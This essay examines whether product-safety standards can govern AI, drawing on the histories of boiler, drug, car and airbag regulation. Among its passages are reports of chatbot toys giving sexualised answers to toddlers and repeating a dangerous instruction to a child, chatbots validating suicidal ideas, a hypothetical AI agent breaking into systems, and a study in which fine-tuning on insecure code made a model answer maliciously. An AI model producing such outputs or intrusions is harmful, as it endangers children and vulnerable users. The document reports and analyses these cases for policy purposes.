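# Whether Product Safety Standards Can Be Applied to AI Systems

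## What is a product safety standard, and who wants one for AI?

A product safety standard is a written, checkable specification of how a maker must design, test or manage a product to keep its risks acceptable. Boilers, cots, kettles, cars and aircraft all have such standards. Laws also require makers to sell safe goods, and agencies can take unsafe ones off the market. Outside a few fields such as medicine, artificial intelligence (AI) has much less of this standardization and legal oversight, and in 2026 several executives and politicians asked for more.

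Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said on a BBC podcast released on 11 October 2026, "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI." He added that cartons of milk face rules and inspection too. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) describes three measures that Smith wants. The first is an emergency brake for any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, installed both at the company that runs the model and in the cloud infrastructure underneath it. The second is a legal duty to report incidents, so that if an AI agent (a system that takes actions on computers by itself) breaks into someone's systems, the victim is told, as already happens after a data breach. The third, which Smith called the biggest and most important, is a sign-off by government evaluators before a company releases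 a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

Smith has used the milk carton comparison since at least February 2024, when it appeared in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024). He has been less consistent about the need for legislation. *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* (Hersey, 2026) reports that he told a summit in India in February 2026 that AI firms can behave well without legislation on matters like protecting children. The two positions are compatible, since a firm may know what is right and still want its competitors bound by law. But Smith also has a commercial interest. In July 2026 he described American AI policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026). A company that faces official intervention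 anyway will usually prefer rules it can read in advance, and Microsoft can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can.

British MPs and peers drew a similar comparison in November 2026, when they called for chatbots to go through safety testing as medicines and air fryers do. The same month, 52 MPs and peers made a narrower demand, that toys containing chatbots be taken off sale until they were proved safe, as Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*.

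### Approval and self-declaration

Medicines and air fryers go on sale through nearly opposite processes. A medicine needs pre-market approval, which means the company may not sell it until an authority has reviewed the evidence and approved it. In Britain, the company sends the medicines regulator a large file of data from laboratory work, manufacturing and patient trials, and the regulator's own assessors decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

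Air fryers go on sale without an official checking them first. The maker tests the design or pays a laboratory to do so, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration that the product meets the rules, and puts a mark on the casing. This is called self-declaration, and the maker is responsible for the declaration. The state does most of its work after the product goes on sale, when inspectors can demand the file, buy and test samples, and order the product off the shelves.

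Approval is expensive and delays good products along with bad ones, while self-declaration lets a bad product into people's homes until someone notices. That risk is tolerable for kitchen appliances because engineers have learned over a century how they fail (they burn people, shock them or catch fire) and have a test for each failure. Nobody can reliably predict a new drug's side effects from its chemical formula, so regulators require trials before approving it.

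Smith's examples also differ in whether a regulator must approve the product before it is used. A manufacturer can declare for itself that a washing machine meets the rules and then sell it. Food authorities inspect dairies and sample their milk, but they do not approve each carton. Smith also mentioned aircraft, and aviation regulators do certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers. In demanding government sign-off for AI, Smith is therefore asking for much more than parity with washing machines. Someone could accept that AI should have at least as many rules as a household appliance and still reject pre-market approval.

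AI chatbot toys show self-declaration at its weakest. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that a plush rabbit marketed for toddlers gave sexualised answers to questions. It was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. The government and the two retailers began to investigate after the rabbit was already on sale. Better enforcement of the existing rules would help, but perhaps not enough, because a toy could pass the traditional tests for choking, flammability and chemicals and still say something sexual to a two-year-old.

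### The parts of a safety regime

A standard is only one part of the arrangement that keeps an air fryer from hurting people. The law supplies the aim, in very general words: electrical equipment on sale must be safe. That is little help to an engineer, so the standard turns it into tests. The international standards for household appliances limit how hot a handle may get and how much current may leak to someone touching the casing, and they also cover what happens when a tester deliberately disables a thermostat. The conformity check is the step at which somebody compares the product with the requirements. That somebody may be the maker, a private laboratory or a public authority. (European law gives some standards, called harmonised standards, a special status at this step.)

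Post-market surveillance is the collection of evidence about a product's harms and faults after it is sold, including customers' complaints and samples that inspectors take apart. If the evidence is bad enough, the product is recalled, and the maker takes it back or repairs it. For a product that runs on software, the repair may be an update over the internet. Product liability law makes makers pay for the harm their defective products cause, which gives them a reason to keep looking for faults that no standard mentions.

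The parts work badly alone. Without surveillance, the people who write a standard never learn which accidents it missed, and an agency that hears of no incidents can make little use of a power to recall. Smith's list includes some of these parts and omits others, including liability. His sign-off is a conformity check by the state, his incident reports are a form of surveillance, and his brake is a design requirement that serves some of the purpose of a recall.

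The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gives a fuller list in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in the British arrangements for AI. Several closely match the parts above: a definition of the harms and the acceptable risks, safety evidence before release, independent verification of developers' claims, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop, and liability and redress. Two of the others have no obvious counterpart in kitchen appliances. The committee wants controls on how companies train models and use them internally before any sale, whereas an air fryer poses no danger to the public until it leaves the factory. It also wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, whereas a manufacturer can recall an air fryer.

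Britain does have a government body that tests models, the AI Security Institute, and Smith cites its technical skill as his reason for wanting Britain to lead. But developers do not have to submit their models for testing before selling them. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute evaluates models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with the leading developers. It had tested more than 30 models since November 2023.

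The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says many laws may already apply to some AI systems, but it calls the legal landscape as a whole "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them. A witness before a committee of the UK Parliament said very few rules apply to developing, selling or buying AI, except in safety domains such as medicine. On this evidence, Smith's remark that AI is less regulated than milk is about right for a general chatbot in Britain, where lawmakers wrote the main product-safety statutes with physical goods in mind. It is wrong for an AI program sold to diagnose disease, which has to satisfy the rules for medical devices.

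### Standards for products and standards for organisations

Standards also differ in what they regulate. A performance standard sets measurable requirements for a product, such as a limit on how hot an air fryer's handle can get. A process standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, such as how it records and manages risks.

ISO 26262 is a process standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. According to *SafetyLens* (2020), it makes safety work part of product development from the start. Engineers assess the risk from hazardous situations and choose measures to reduce it. They write safety goals, derive functional and technical requirements from those goals, and then derive requirements for particular pieces of software and hardware. For adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, a safety goal might be that the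 car never accelerates towards an obstacle. One of the resulting software requirements might be that the program ignores physically impossible radar readings.

A performance standard is much easier to enforce than a process standard because an inspector can check compliance by measuring something, such as a temperature, but someone has to know what to measure and which value is safe. A process standard can take effect before anyone knows that, which makes it attractive for a new technology, but a company can hold every required meeting and file every required record and still build something dangerous. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) found that writers of AI standards usually draw on existing safety research and known approaches from elsewhere, and that data-based assurance was still relatively uncommon. Its rarity is a limitation for products that get their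 behaviour from data.

### What there is to test

A modern AI system is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted, over many rounds of training on examples, until the outputs came close to what the developers wanted. Developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so an inspector can't read it from a blueprint. The system also includes ordinary software, such as an operator's standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and connections to other programs. The outputs also depend partly on what users ask.

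These layers often belong to different parties. A talking teddy bear for a three-year-old might contain one company's language model and another company's app inside a third company's plush body. A safety standard has to specify what each company must do. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often less powerful and less able to identify the risks.

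Terms from safety engineering help describe what can go wrong. One of the toys in Mortimer's reporting repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. A failure mode is the particular way a system goes wrong, which in this case is that the toy will pass on a dangerous instruction. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is that a toy a small child trusts is telling the child to jump. It is a hazard whether or not anyone has been hurt, and testing aims to find it before anyone is.

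The third term, intended use, causes more trouble. It means the purpose for which a maker sells a product. Inspectors usually judge safety against that purpose, though many regimes also expect makers to consider foreseeable misuse. In mental health, this approach can miss serious risks. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (2026), an informal group of MPs and peers, reported that the greatest risks came from systems that fall just outside medical-device regulation but that the public use as therapists. Til Wykes, a clinical psychologist, told the group that generative AI colludes with delusions and validates suicidal ideas. According to her data, models instructed to act like therapists did so only around 45% of the time, no better than generic chatbots and sometimes worse.

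A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression takes on the duties of a medical-device maker, but one that sells much the same chatbot for general conversation may not, even if thousands of depressed people confide in it. Someone writing a standard for kettles can list nearly everything people do with them, but the most capable AI models have no single intended use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes.

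### Datasheets for datasets

Researchers tried to apply product-safety practice to AI well before the argument about milk. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, March 2018) proposed that every public dataset (a collection of examples that developers use to train or test models) should come with a short standard document describing it. It also proposed datasheets for ready-made models and commercial AI services. Five of the paper's seven authors worked at Microsoft Research.

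Gebru and colleagues modeled their datasheets for datasets on those used in electronics, where even the cheapest resistor has one. Their draft gives the example of a capacitor, a part that stores charge. Its datasheet lists its operating temperatures, its dimensions and how far its capacitance may stray from the nominal value, and includes a graph of how its properties drift over 1,000 hours. A dataset's sheet would run to three to five pages and cover how its creators gathered the data, what tests they had run, which uses they recommended and which regulations applied. For data about people, it would also cover demographics and consent. Gebru and colleagues wrote two sample datasheets, one for a well-known set of face photographs and one for a collection used to train programs to tell positive text from negative.

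They chose electronics because a small defect in one component can do damage far away in the larger system. A biased model inside a bigger product, they argued, is like a faulty resistor in a circuit, and its effects are just as hard to trace. They cited commercial programs that classified the gender of light-skinned men almost perfectly but misclassified up to 33% of darker-skinned women. A buyer with no information about the data would have had little warning of these errors.

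This earliest version also discussed cars and clinical trials. Cars, like AI, were introduced with few safety checks. When engineers later ran crash tests, almost all the dummies they used were modelled on male bodies, which Gebru and colleagues saw as a "bad dataset" problem. They also cited the American rule that a review board and the Food and Drug Administration must approve an application, with early evidence of safety, before anyone tests a drug on people. They expected AI to need laws too, particularly for high-stakes uses, and called standard documentation a first step.

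Gebru and colleagues also asked why hardware makers provide datasheets. Buyers need the details because a one-line description of a component doesn't tell them where they can safely use it. Sellers fear product liability, since they may have to pay for the damage if a part fails in a use they never ruled out. The need for details carries over to datasets fairly well. Fear of liability is a weaker motive there, because research groups that give their data away have no customers to lose and because many AI failure modes are harder to see, as Gebru and colleagues conceded in the draft.

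The proposal survived as a convention among researchers. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats it as an existing standard and suggests that adding a few questions would make it work for security too. Car engineers have meanwhile moved towards something stricter. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, names properties that a dataset should have if it is used to support a safety case, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) checked the published documentation of widely used driving datasets against them. The survey recorded whether there was enough information to support a safety argument, but did not certify the datasets. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three collections of recordings from real roads, did best on integrity, correctness, traceability and verifiability. Their documentation was thinner on completeness and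 on representativeness, where the crash-test dummies had also fallen short.

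## How did safety standards for earlier technologies develop?

The crash tests and drug trials that Gebru and colleagues took as models came late in the history of their industries. Boilers, medicines and cars all sold widely before any national authority checked them, and each got its main safety rules after deaths that newspapers reported in detail. The usual account, that engineers learned from accidents what to require, is roughly right, but safety was often improving before the rules arrived, some rules had no measurable effect, and a rule about airbags caused deaths.

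### Steam boilers

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because the boiler might burst. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. Steamboat owners were the first to use them widely. The American Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on software safety, cites this estimate in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

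Engineers responded to boiler explosions by adding valves that released steam when the pressure became dangerous and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson gives two reasons. Nobody properly understood what happened inside a boiler, and designers had assumed that operators would be careful, when in fact operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its valve. Owners and operators took most of the blame, and designers took very little.

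The US government's first research grant for a technical question funded a study of steamboat boiler explosions. After a boiler explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. From 1831 to 1836, the institute ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and then detonated. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers read it.

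Congress passed a steamboat safety act in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The act barred the new inspectors from having any interest in making boilers or engines, but gave them no criteria for an inspection. Their only income was a five-dollar fee from the owner of each boat they inspected, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Congress passed a second act in 1852, after seven explosions in eight months had killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new act required government inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure. It also capped boiler pressure, required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and introduced licences for engineers.

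Steamboat boilers on the western rivers were becoming safer before the 1852 act, which historians used to present as the rescue of an industry out of control. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) divided the number of explosions by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The rate fell from about 0.08 explosions per million person-miles in 1825 to under 0.006 in 1851, before any effective regulation. Boilermakers were using better iron, and a new kind of pump kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, which was when most explosions happened.

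Langlois and colleagues then estimated the effect of each law and found no detectable effect from the 1838 act but a large one from the 1852 act. From 1853 to 1860, the explosion rate averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted, though the gap had narrowed by 1860. Eight years is a short series, and the new pumps, which were spreading at about the same time, may explain some of the difference. Still, the contrast between the two acts is good evidence that a specific test, carried out by inspectors who don't depend on the owner's fee, prevents more explosions than a vague duty to inspect.

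The 1852 act did not cover boilers on land. In Britain, insurers inspected these boilers. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, describes a company that charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 shillings to insure it. Insurers' engineers visited five times a year, went inside the boiler once, and looked for corrosion. In the 1860s, about 2 in 10,000 insured boilers exploded each year, compared with a British average of about 6 in 10,000. Careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. By 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people a year in Britain and 383 in the United States.

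American insurers worked the same way but covered fewer boilers. Fitch reports in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that they spent about half of all premiums on inspection, and that inspectors found nearly 179,000 defects in 1915, about 22,000 of them dangerous.

The American boiler code arose from the explosion of an insured boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 20 March 1905. The explosion brought down part of the building, and fire trapped people in the wreckage. Of the 200 people in that part, 58 died and 117 were injured. An inspector had gone inside the boiler on 28 December and pronounced it safe, and it had stood idle from then until the day before the explosion. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in the insurer's magazine, *The Locomotive*, attributed the explosion to a crack in the boiler's shell. The maker had formed the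 shell by overlapping the edges of iron plates and riveting them together, and the crack had grown from the hidden surface between two plates. No known test could find such a crack until it broke through.

The insurer had an obvious motive to call the crack undetectable, but two state inspectors agreed with it at the inquest nine days later. American Machinist had carried a similar report in 1897, about a boiler in Rochester that blew up minutes after an insurance inspector entered the room. Enginemen had been blamed for boiler explosions for decades, but the district attorney at Brockton charged nobody and said that whoever had devised that type of boiler was morally responsible.

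Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to *Engineering History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME formed its own committee in 1911. Some boiler manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted separate rules, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The first code came out in 1915 and had 114 small pages. By 2001 it had more than 16,000, and 49 of the 50 states have now written parts of it into law, ASME reports. Later editions dealt with the Brockton crack by restricting overlapped seams. The 1971 edition allowed these seams along a boiler only if it was no more than 36 inches across, half the width of the 72-inch Brockton boiler, and its pressure was no more than 100 pounds per square inch, according to *Inspection of Riveted Boilers*, a training document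 from the California Department of Industrial Relations.

### Medicines

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that doctors already prescribed as tablets. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. No law required the company to test for toxicity, and it tested the mixture only for taste, smell and appearance.

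More than 100 people died, many of them children. In October, within days of the first reports, chemists working for the American Medical Association identified the solvent as the cause. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out almost its whole field staff to recover the bottles, but it could seize them only because the label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

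A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It passed in June 1938, eight months after the poisonings became known. A new clause required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The drug could then go on sale unless the FDA objected within a set period, normally 60 days.

The 1938 act helped keep thalidomide off the American market. A German company had sold this sedative since 1957, and pregnant women took it for nausea. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte et al., 2025) puts the toll at more than 10,000 babies born with severe physical abnormalities. An American company applied to sell the drug in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who handled the application, was still asking for better safety data in November 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia traced the deformities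 to the drug. Some American women did take it, because the American company had handed out samples for what it called clinical trials.

In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove through controlled trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA now had to approve each drug explicitly, whereas before a drug could go on sale if the agency let a deadline pass. Patients in trials had to give consent, and drug makers had to report side effects. The main new duty, to prove efficacy, would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, so Eguiluz and colleagues overstate the law's effect when they write that it ensured a disaster like thalidomide would not happen again. The efficacy requirement came from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had drafted after hearings on drug prices, and the thalidomide scandal won the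 bill enough votes to pass.

The efficacy rule removed many ineffective medicines from the market. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products that had gone on sale under the 1938 act, it found about 1,050 ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after 1962. Critics replied that new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too, and that many of the missing drugs would have been of little value. The required trials also did not reveal every danger. The painkiller Vioxx met the American requirements in 1999, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale.

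### Cars and seat belts

For decades the car industry and most road safety campaigners blamed crashes on bad driving. From the 1940s a few researchers studied what injured people in a crash. They found that many injuries came from a "second collision", when the occupant hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. Engineers could make these parts less dangerous even if drivers never improved.

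Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought this work to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. The book opened with the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension Nader accused of making it prone to go out of control. General Motors had Nader followed by private detectives, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law that September. (In 1972 government testers concluded that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars. Nader's broader argument about design did not depend on it.)

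The first US federal safety standards for cars applied from the 1968 model year, with requirements including seat belts, steering columns that collapse on impact, and brakes with two separate circuits. But seat belts protect only people who wear them, so the regulator required that 1974 models not start until the front occupants had fastened theirs. This annoyed drivers so much that Congress banned the requirement within the year. In the early 1980s, only about one in seven Americans wore a seat belt. Use rose after states began to fine people for not wearing one, starting with New York in 1984, and reached 86% by 2012.

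Road death rates fell both before and after federal safety standards took hold, which makes the effect of the standards hard to isolate. In figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce for comparison with steamboats, the rate fell 70%, from 0.182 deaths per million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s to 0.055 in 1967. It then more than halved, to 0.026, by 1987. Defenders of the 1966 act can point out that the decline sped up from under 1% a year between 1957 and 1967 to almost 5% a year over the next decade. Sceptics can reply that the rate had fallen just as fast between the mid-1940s and 1957 without federal standards, and that an oil crisis and a national 55 mph speed limit contributed to the fall in the 1970s.

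### Did safer cars make drivers more reckless?

In 1975 Peltzman argued that car safety standards had saved no lives on balance. He reasoned that drivers accept some risk to arrive sooner or enjoy the drive, so they will drive faster if their cars make crashes less deadly. Occupants would then benefit less than engineers expect, and pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect, would be in more danger.

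Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers, and used it to project deaths to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths should have dropped well below the projection, but the actual total was close to it. Fewer car occupants died per crash, but there were more crashes and more deaths among people outside cars.

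Critics disputed both Peltzman's data and his model. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, pointed out that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars during a boom in motorcycling, so some of the harm he attributed to reckless drivers reflected the growing number of motorcyclists. Robertson also proposed a more direct check. If protected drivers become careless, cars built to the new standards should hit more pedestrians than older cars do, but they did not. Other economists found that Peltzman's result was sensitive to the form of the equations. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found some change in behaviour, but too little to cancel the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared states as their seat-belt laws took effect and found no significant sign that drivers compensated by driving less carefully.

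The effect probably depends on whether drivers can feel the protection. They don't notice a collapsing steering column until they crash, so it gives them no reason to speed, but they can feel better brakes whenever they slow down. In a trial with Munich taxis, cabs with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them, and their drivers drove less cautiously. Peltzman identified a real mechanism, but the claim that it cancelled the gains from the 1966 act has not held up.

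A reasonable guess is that standards account for about a third of the fall in road deaths per mile since the 1960s, with a wide margin on either side. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the federal road safety agency, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960 and had cut an occupant's risk of death by 56%, or a factor of about 2.3. The overall death rate fell by a factor of 4.8, from 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.14 in 2012. By this rough calculation, safer vehicles account for about half of the improvement, and the rest came from better roads, less drunk driving, faster medical care and other changes. The share due to standards is smaller because Kahane included equipment that makers fitted before any rule required it and some that no rule ever required.

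### Airbags

When the US rules on airbags were being developed, most Americans did not wear seat belts. The standard therefore required a car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. To stop a heavy body already moving forward, the airbag had to be large and open in a fraction of the time it takes to blink.

In the 1990s, airbags killed people in low-speed crashes that they should have survived. A bag that was still expanding could hit a small driver sitting close to the wheel or a child in the front seat. By the spring of 2000, the agency had confirmed about 160 such deaths, more than half of them children. Airbags had saved over 5,000 people by then, mostly adults, so the standard did more good than harm overall, even though the early bags did more harm than good for children in the front seat.

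Carmakers had known about the danger airbags posed to children since tests in the 1970s. The agency required warning labels in 1996 and introduced a gentler test in 1997 that let carmakers reduce the force of the bags. In May 2000 it rewrote the rule, requiring carmakers to run tests with dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six, and to phase in the new systems between 2003 and 2006. The earlier performance standard had pushed every manufacturer towards the same excessive force because it measured protection for only one kind of body. It was also based on low seat belt use, but by the mid-1990s well over half of Americans wore their belts.

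### From failure to rule

These histories follow the same sequence. A product hurts people, someone investigates, and enough experts agree on a cause that it becomes hard to dispute. Legislators or engineers then write a rule aimed at that cause, and somebody checks that manufacturers follow it. When the product later fails in a way the rule didn't cover, the process repeats.

| Case | Harm | Cause agreed | Rule | Later failure |
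|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | From 1816 | Experiments 1831–36, widely read only from 1849 | 1838 (weak), 1852 | *Sultana*, 1865 |
| US factory boilers | Brockton, March 1905 | Nine days | Massachusetts 1908, ASME code 1915 | Continual revisions |
| Elixir sulfanilamide | Autumn 1937 | Days | June 1938 | Thalidomide (mostly abroad) |
| Thalidomide | On sale from 1957 | November 1961 | October 1962 | Vioxx, withdrawn 2004 |
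| Car interiors | From the first cars | 1940s and 1950s | 1966 act, 1968 models | Airbag deaths |
| Airbags | From 1990 | About 1996 | 2000, in force 2003–06 | – |

The time from the first deaths to a working rule ranged from eight months to more than half a century. Investigators found the cause quickly when chemists could analyse a bottle of the product, but slowly when they needed new science, as with steam. Politics explains much of the remaining delay. Both drug laws passed within a year of the cause becoming known because a bill was already before Congress. Where nobody had drafted a rule, it could take a decade or more after people agreed on the cause to adopt one.

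The sequence also has a selection problem, because people remember disasters that led to laws more readily than those that didn't. The *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamship, blew up in April 1865 and killed more than 1,500 people, about 26 times as many as Brockton. According to ASME, the country was preoccupied with the end of the Civil War and took little interest in a full investigation. Rules also protect people only where authorities enforce them. Diethylene glycol in medicines killed more than 80 children in Haiti in the mid-1990s and about 70 in the Gambia in 2022, long after chemists had identified it as the poison in the American elixir.

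### Evidence before the accident

Some governments have set safety standards before having a disaster of their own. France did so for boilers in 1823, because officials had read about explosions in Britain and America. France had only about 200 steam engines at the time and Britain had thousands, so the French could regulate new boilers without condemning many old ones. By 1828 a formula set the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall: *t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3, where *t* is the thickness in millimetres, *d* the diameter in centimetres and *n* the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across running at five atmospheres needed a wall 10.2 millimetres thick.

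In the 1860s, French and British boilers exploded at about the same rate. Fressoz argues that the French rules set a minimum, but state engineers inspected a boiler only once a year and only from outside, so they missed the corrosion that British insurers looked for. A boiler wall that was thick when new could be unsafe twenty years later. France abolished the thickness rule in 1865 and moved towards the British system of regular inspection. In 1882–92, the two countries had explosion rates of 4.8 and 4.9 per 10,000 boilers, while the United States had a rate of 20.

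Civil aviation has much stricter requirements before a product can be used. Eguiluz and colleagues report that the chance of a fatal crash on a departure fell from 1 in 25,000 in North America in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU in recent years, and they credit increasingly strict regulation. Jet engines, radar and flight simulators also contributed, and the figures cannot separate their effects from those of regulation.

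Aviation regulators require the maker of a new airliner to list the ways in which each system could fail and grade each failure by its consequences. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. They derived that figure from past accidents. Older airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gave a limit of one in a billion for each.

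The evidence that aviation regulators demand in advance depends on records of earlier crashes and on the manufacturer's assumptions about what can fail and how pilots will react. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after some of Boeing's assumptions proved wrong.

Nuclear regulators had fewer accidents to learn from. An American company that wants to run a reactor has to show by analysis that the plant would survive a set of imagined accidents, such as the sudden break of its largest cooling pipe. For years regulators focused mostly on these large breaks. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with smaller faults, including a valve that stuck open, and operators made the accident worse because they misread their instruments. A government study had identified small leaks and human error as major risks in 1975, but the industry overhauled its training and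 control rooms only after the accident.

AI is also often compared to nuclear reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear comparison and reports the common objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses across the economy. The objection also applies to some extent to power stations, since a reactor has a single purpose.

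### Conditions for success

The sequence worked best when people could count the harm. Boiler explosions were obvious, and thalidomide caused deformities that were otherwise so rare that a few doctors noticed the cluster. Vioxx was much harder to catch because it caused heart attacks, which are common, and no single doctor could tell which patients would have had one anyway. Measuring risk also required knowing how much people used the technology. Without figures for the distances people travelled on the rivers, historians saw that deaths were rising but missed that the risk was falling.

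Investigators also had to be able to trace the causes of harm. At Brockton, they could find the torn seam and rule out low water because the boiler's safety plug had not melted. Chemists could analyse the elixir left in a bottle. By contrast, when the Franklin Institute began its work, the leading theories of boiler explosions were wrong, and a rule based on them would have prevented few explosions.

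Safety lessons remained useful because designs were stable. By the end of the 1830s, most steamboats on the western rivers used the same basic engine, so a test that detected a weak boiler on one boat would work on others. British manufacturers had told Parliament that standards would be obsolete as soon as they were issued. They had a commercial reason to say so, but their objection is a good one when a product changes faster than a committee can revise the rules for it.

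Accident investigators also had to be independent. The French state engineers who checked boilers tended to blame workers for explosions, since blaming the boiler would have meant admitting that their inspections had missed something. In American aviation, crashes are investigated by a board that has no power to write rules or certify aircraft, and so has no past decisions of that kind to defend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites the poor record of companies checking their own work in other industries as a reason to bring outside auditors into AI companies.

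Someone has to pay for safety, preferably someone who loses money when it fails. British boiler insurers lobbied for the law to hold owners responsible for explosions, because liable owners buy insurance. The insurers had to pay for any explosion of a boiler they insured, which gave them a reason to have an engineer inspect it from the inside. The American steamboat inspectors of 1838, by contrast, received a five-dollar fee whether or not the boat later exploded.

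## Do current AI harms come from a failure to foresee them?

Boilers, drugs and cars became safer partly because people learned how they failed. That history suggests an optimistic argument about AI:

1. AI systems cause harm because their designers did not foresee how the systems would fail.
2. Designers foresee more as they gain experience.
3. So safety standards for AI will catch up, as they did for earlier products.

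History supports the second premise, as long as the makers of the next product hear about the earlier experience, which they often did not with diethylene glycol. The first premise is more doubtful. If a company knew about a danger and sold the product anyway, more experience would not have helped. A standard might still help, but only by forcing the company to act on what it knew, which requires inspectors and penalties as well as a good test.

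### What did the developers know?

AI harms fall into three classes, depending on what people knew or could have known beforehand. Unforeseeable harms are those that nobody could have predicted with the knowledge of the time. Unexamined harms are those that a developer could have found with existing knowledge and an affordable test, but never looked for. Accepted harms are those that somebody in the organisation had identified as a risk, but the organisation released the product anyway. Accepting a risk can be the right decision, as it is in surgery, where patients sign a consent form. People who bear the risks of an AI system often don't know that anyone decided to accept those risks.

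Clear examples of unforeseeable AI harms are hard to find. The nearest may be a laboratory result. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the team discovered by accident. A company whose product went wrong in this way in 2024 could fairly have said that nobody knew it was possible, but a company could not say so in 2026 because the result is now public.

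Deliberate misuse needs separate treatment. Any developer of a program that imitates voices can foresee that criminals will use it for fraud, but not exactly how, because criminals change their methods when a defence starts to work. Accidental failures, such as cracks in boiler plates, don't adapt to inspections, so a fixed test for misuse goes out of date faster than a test for accidents, and past experience is a poorer guide to misuse.

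### Unexamined: an algorithm that ranked patients by cost

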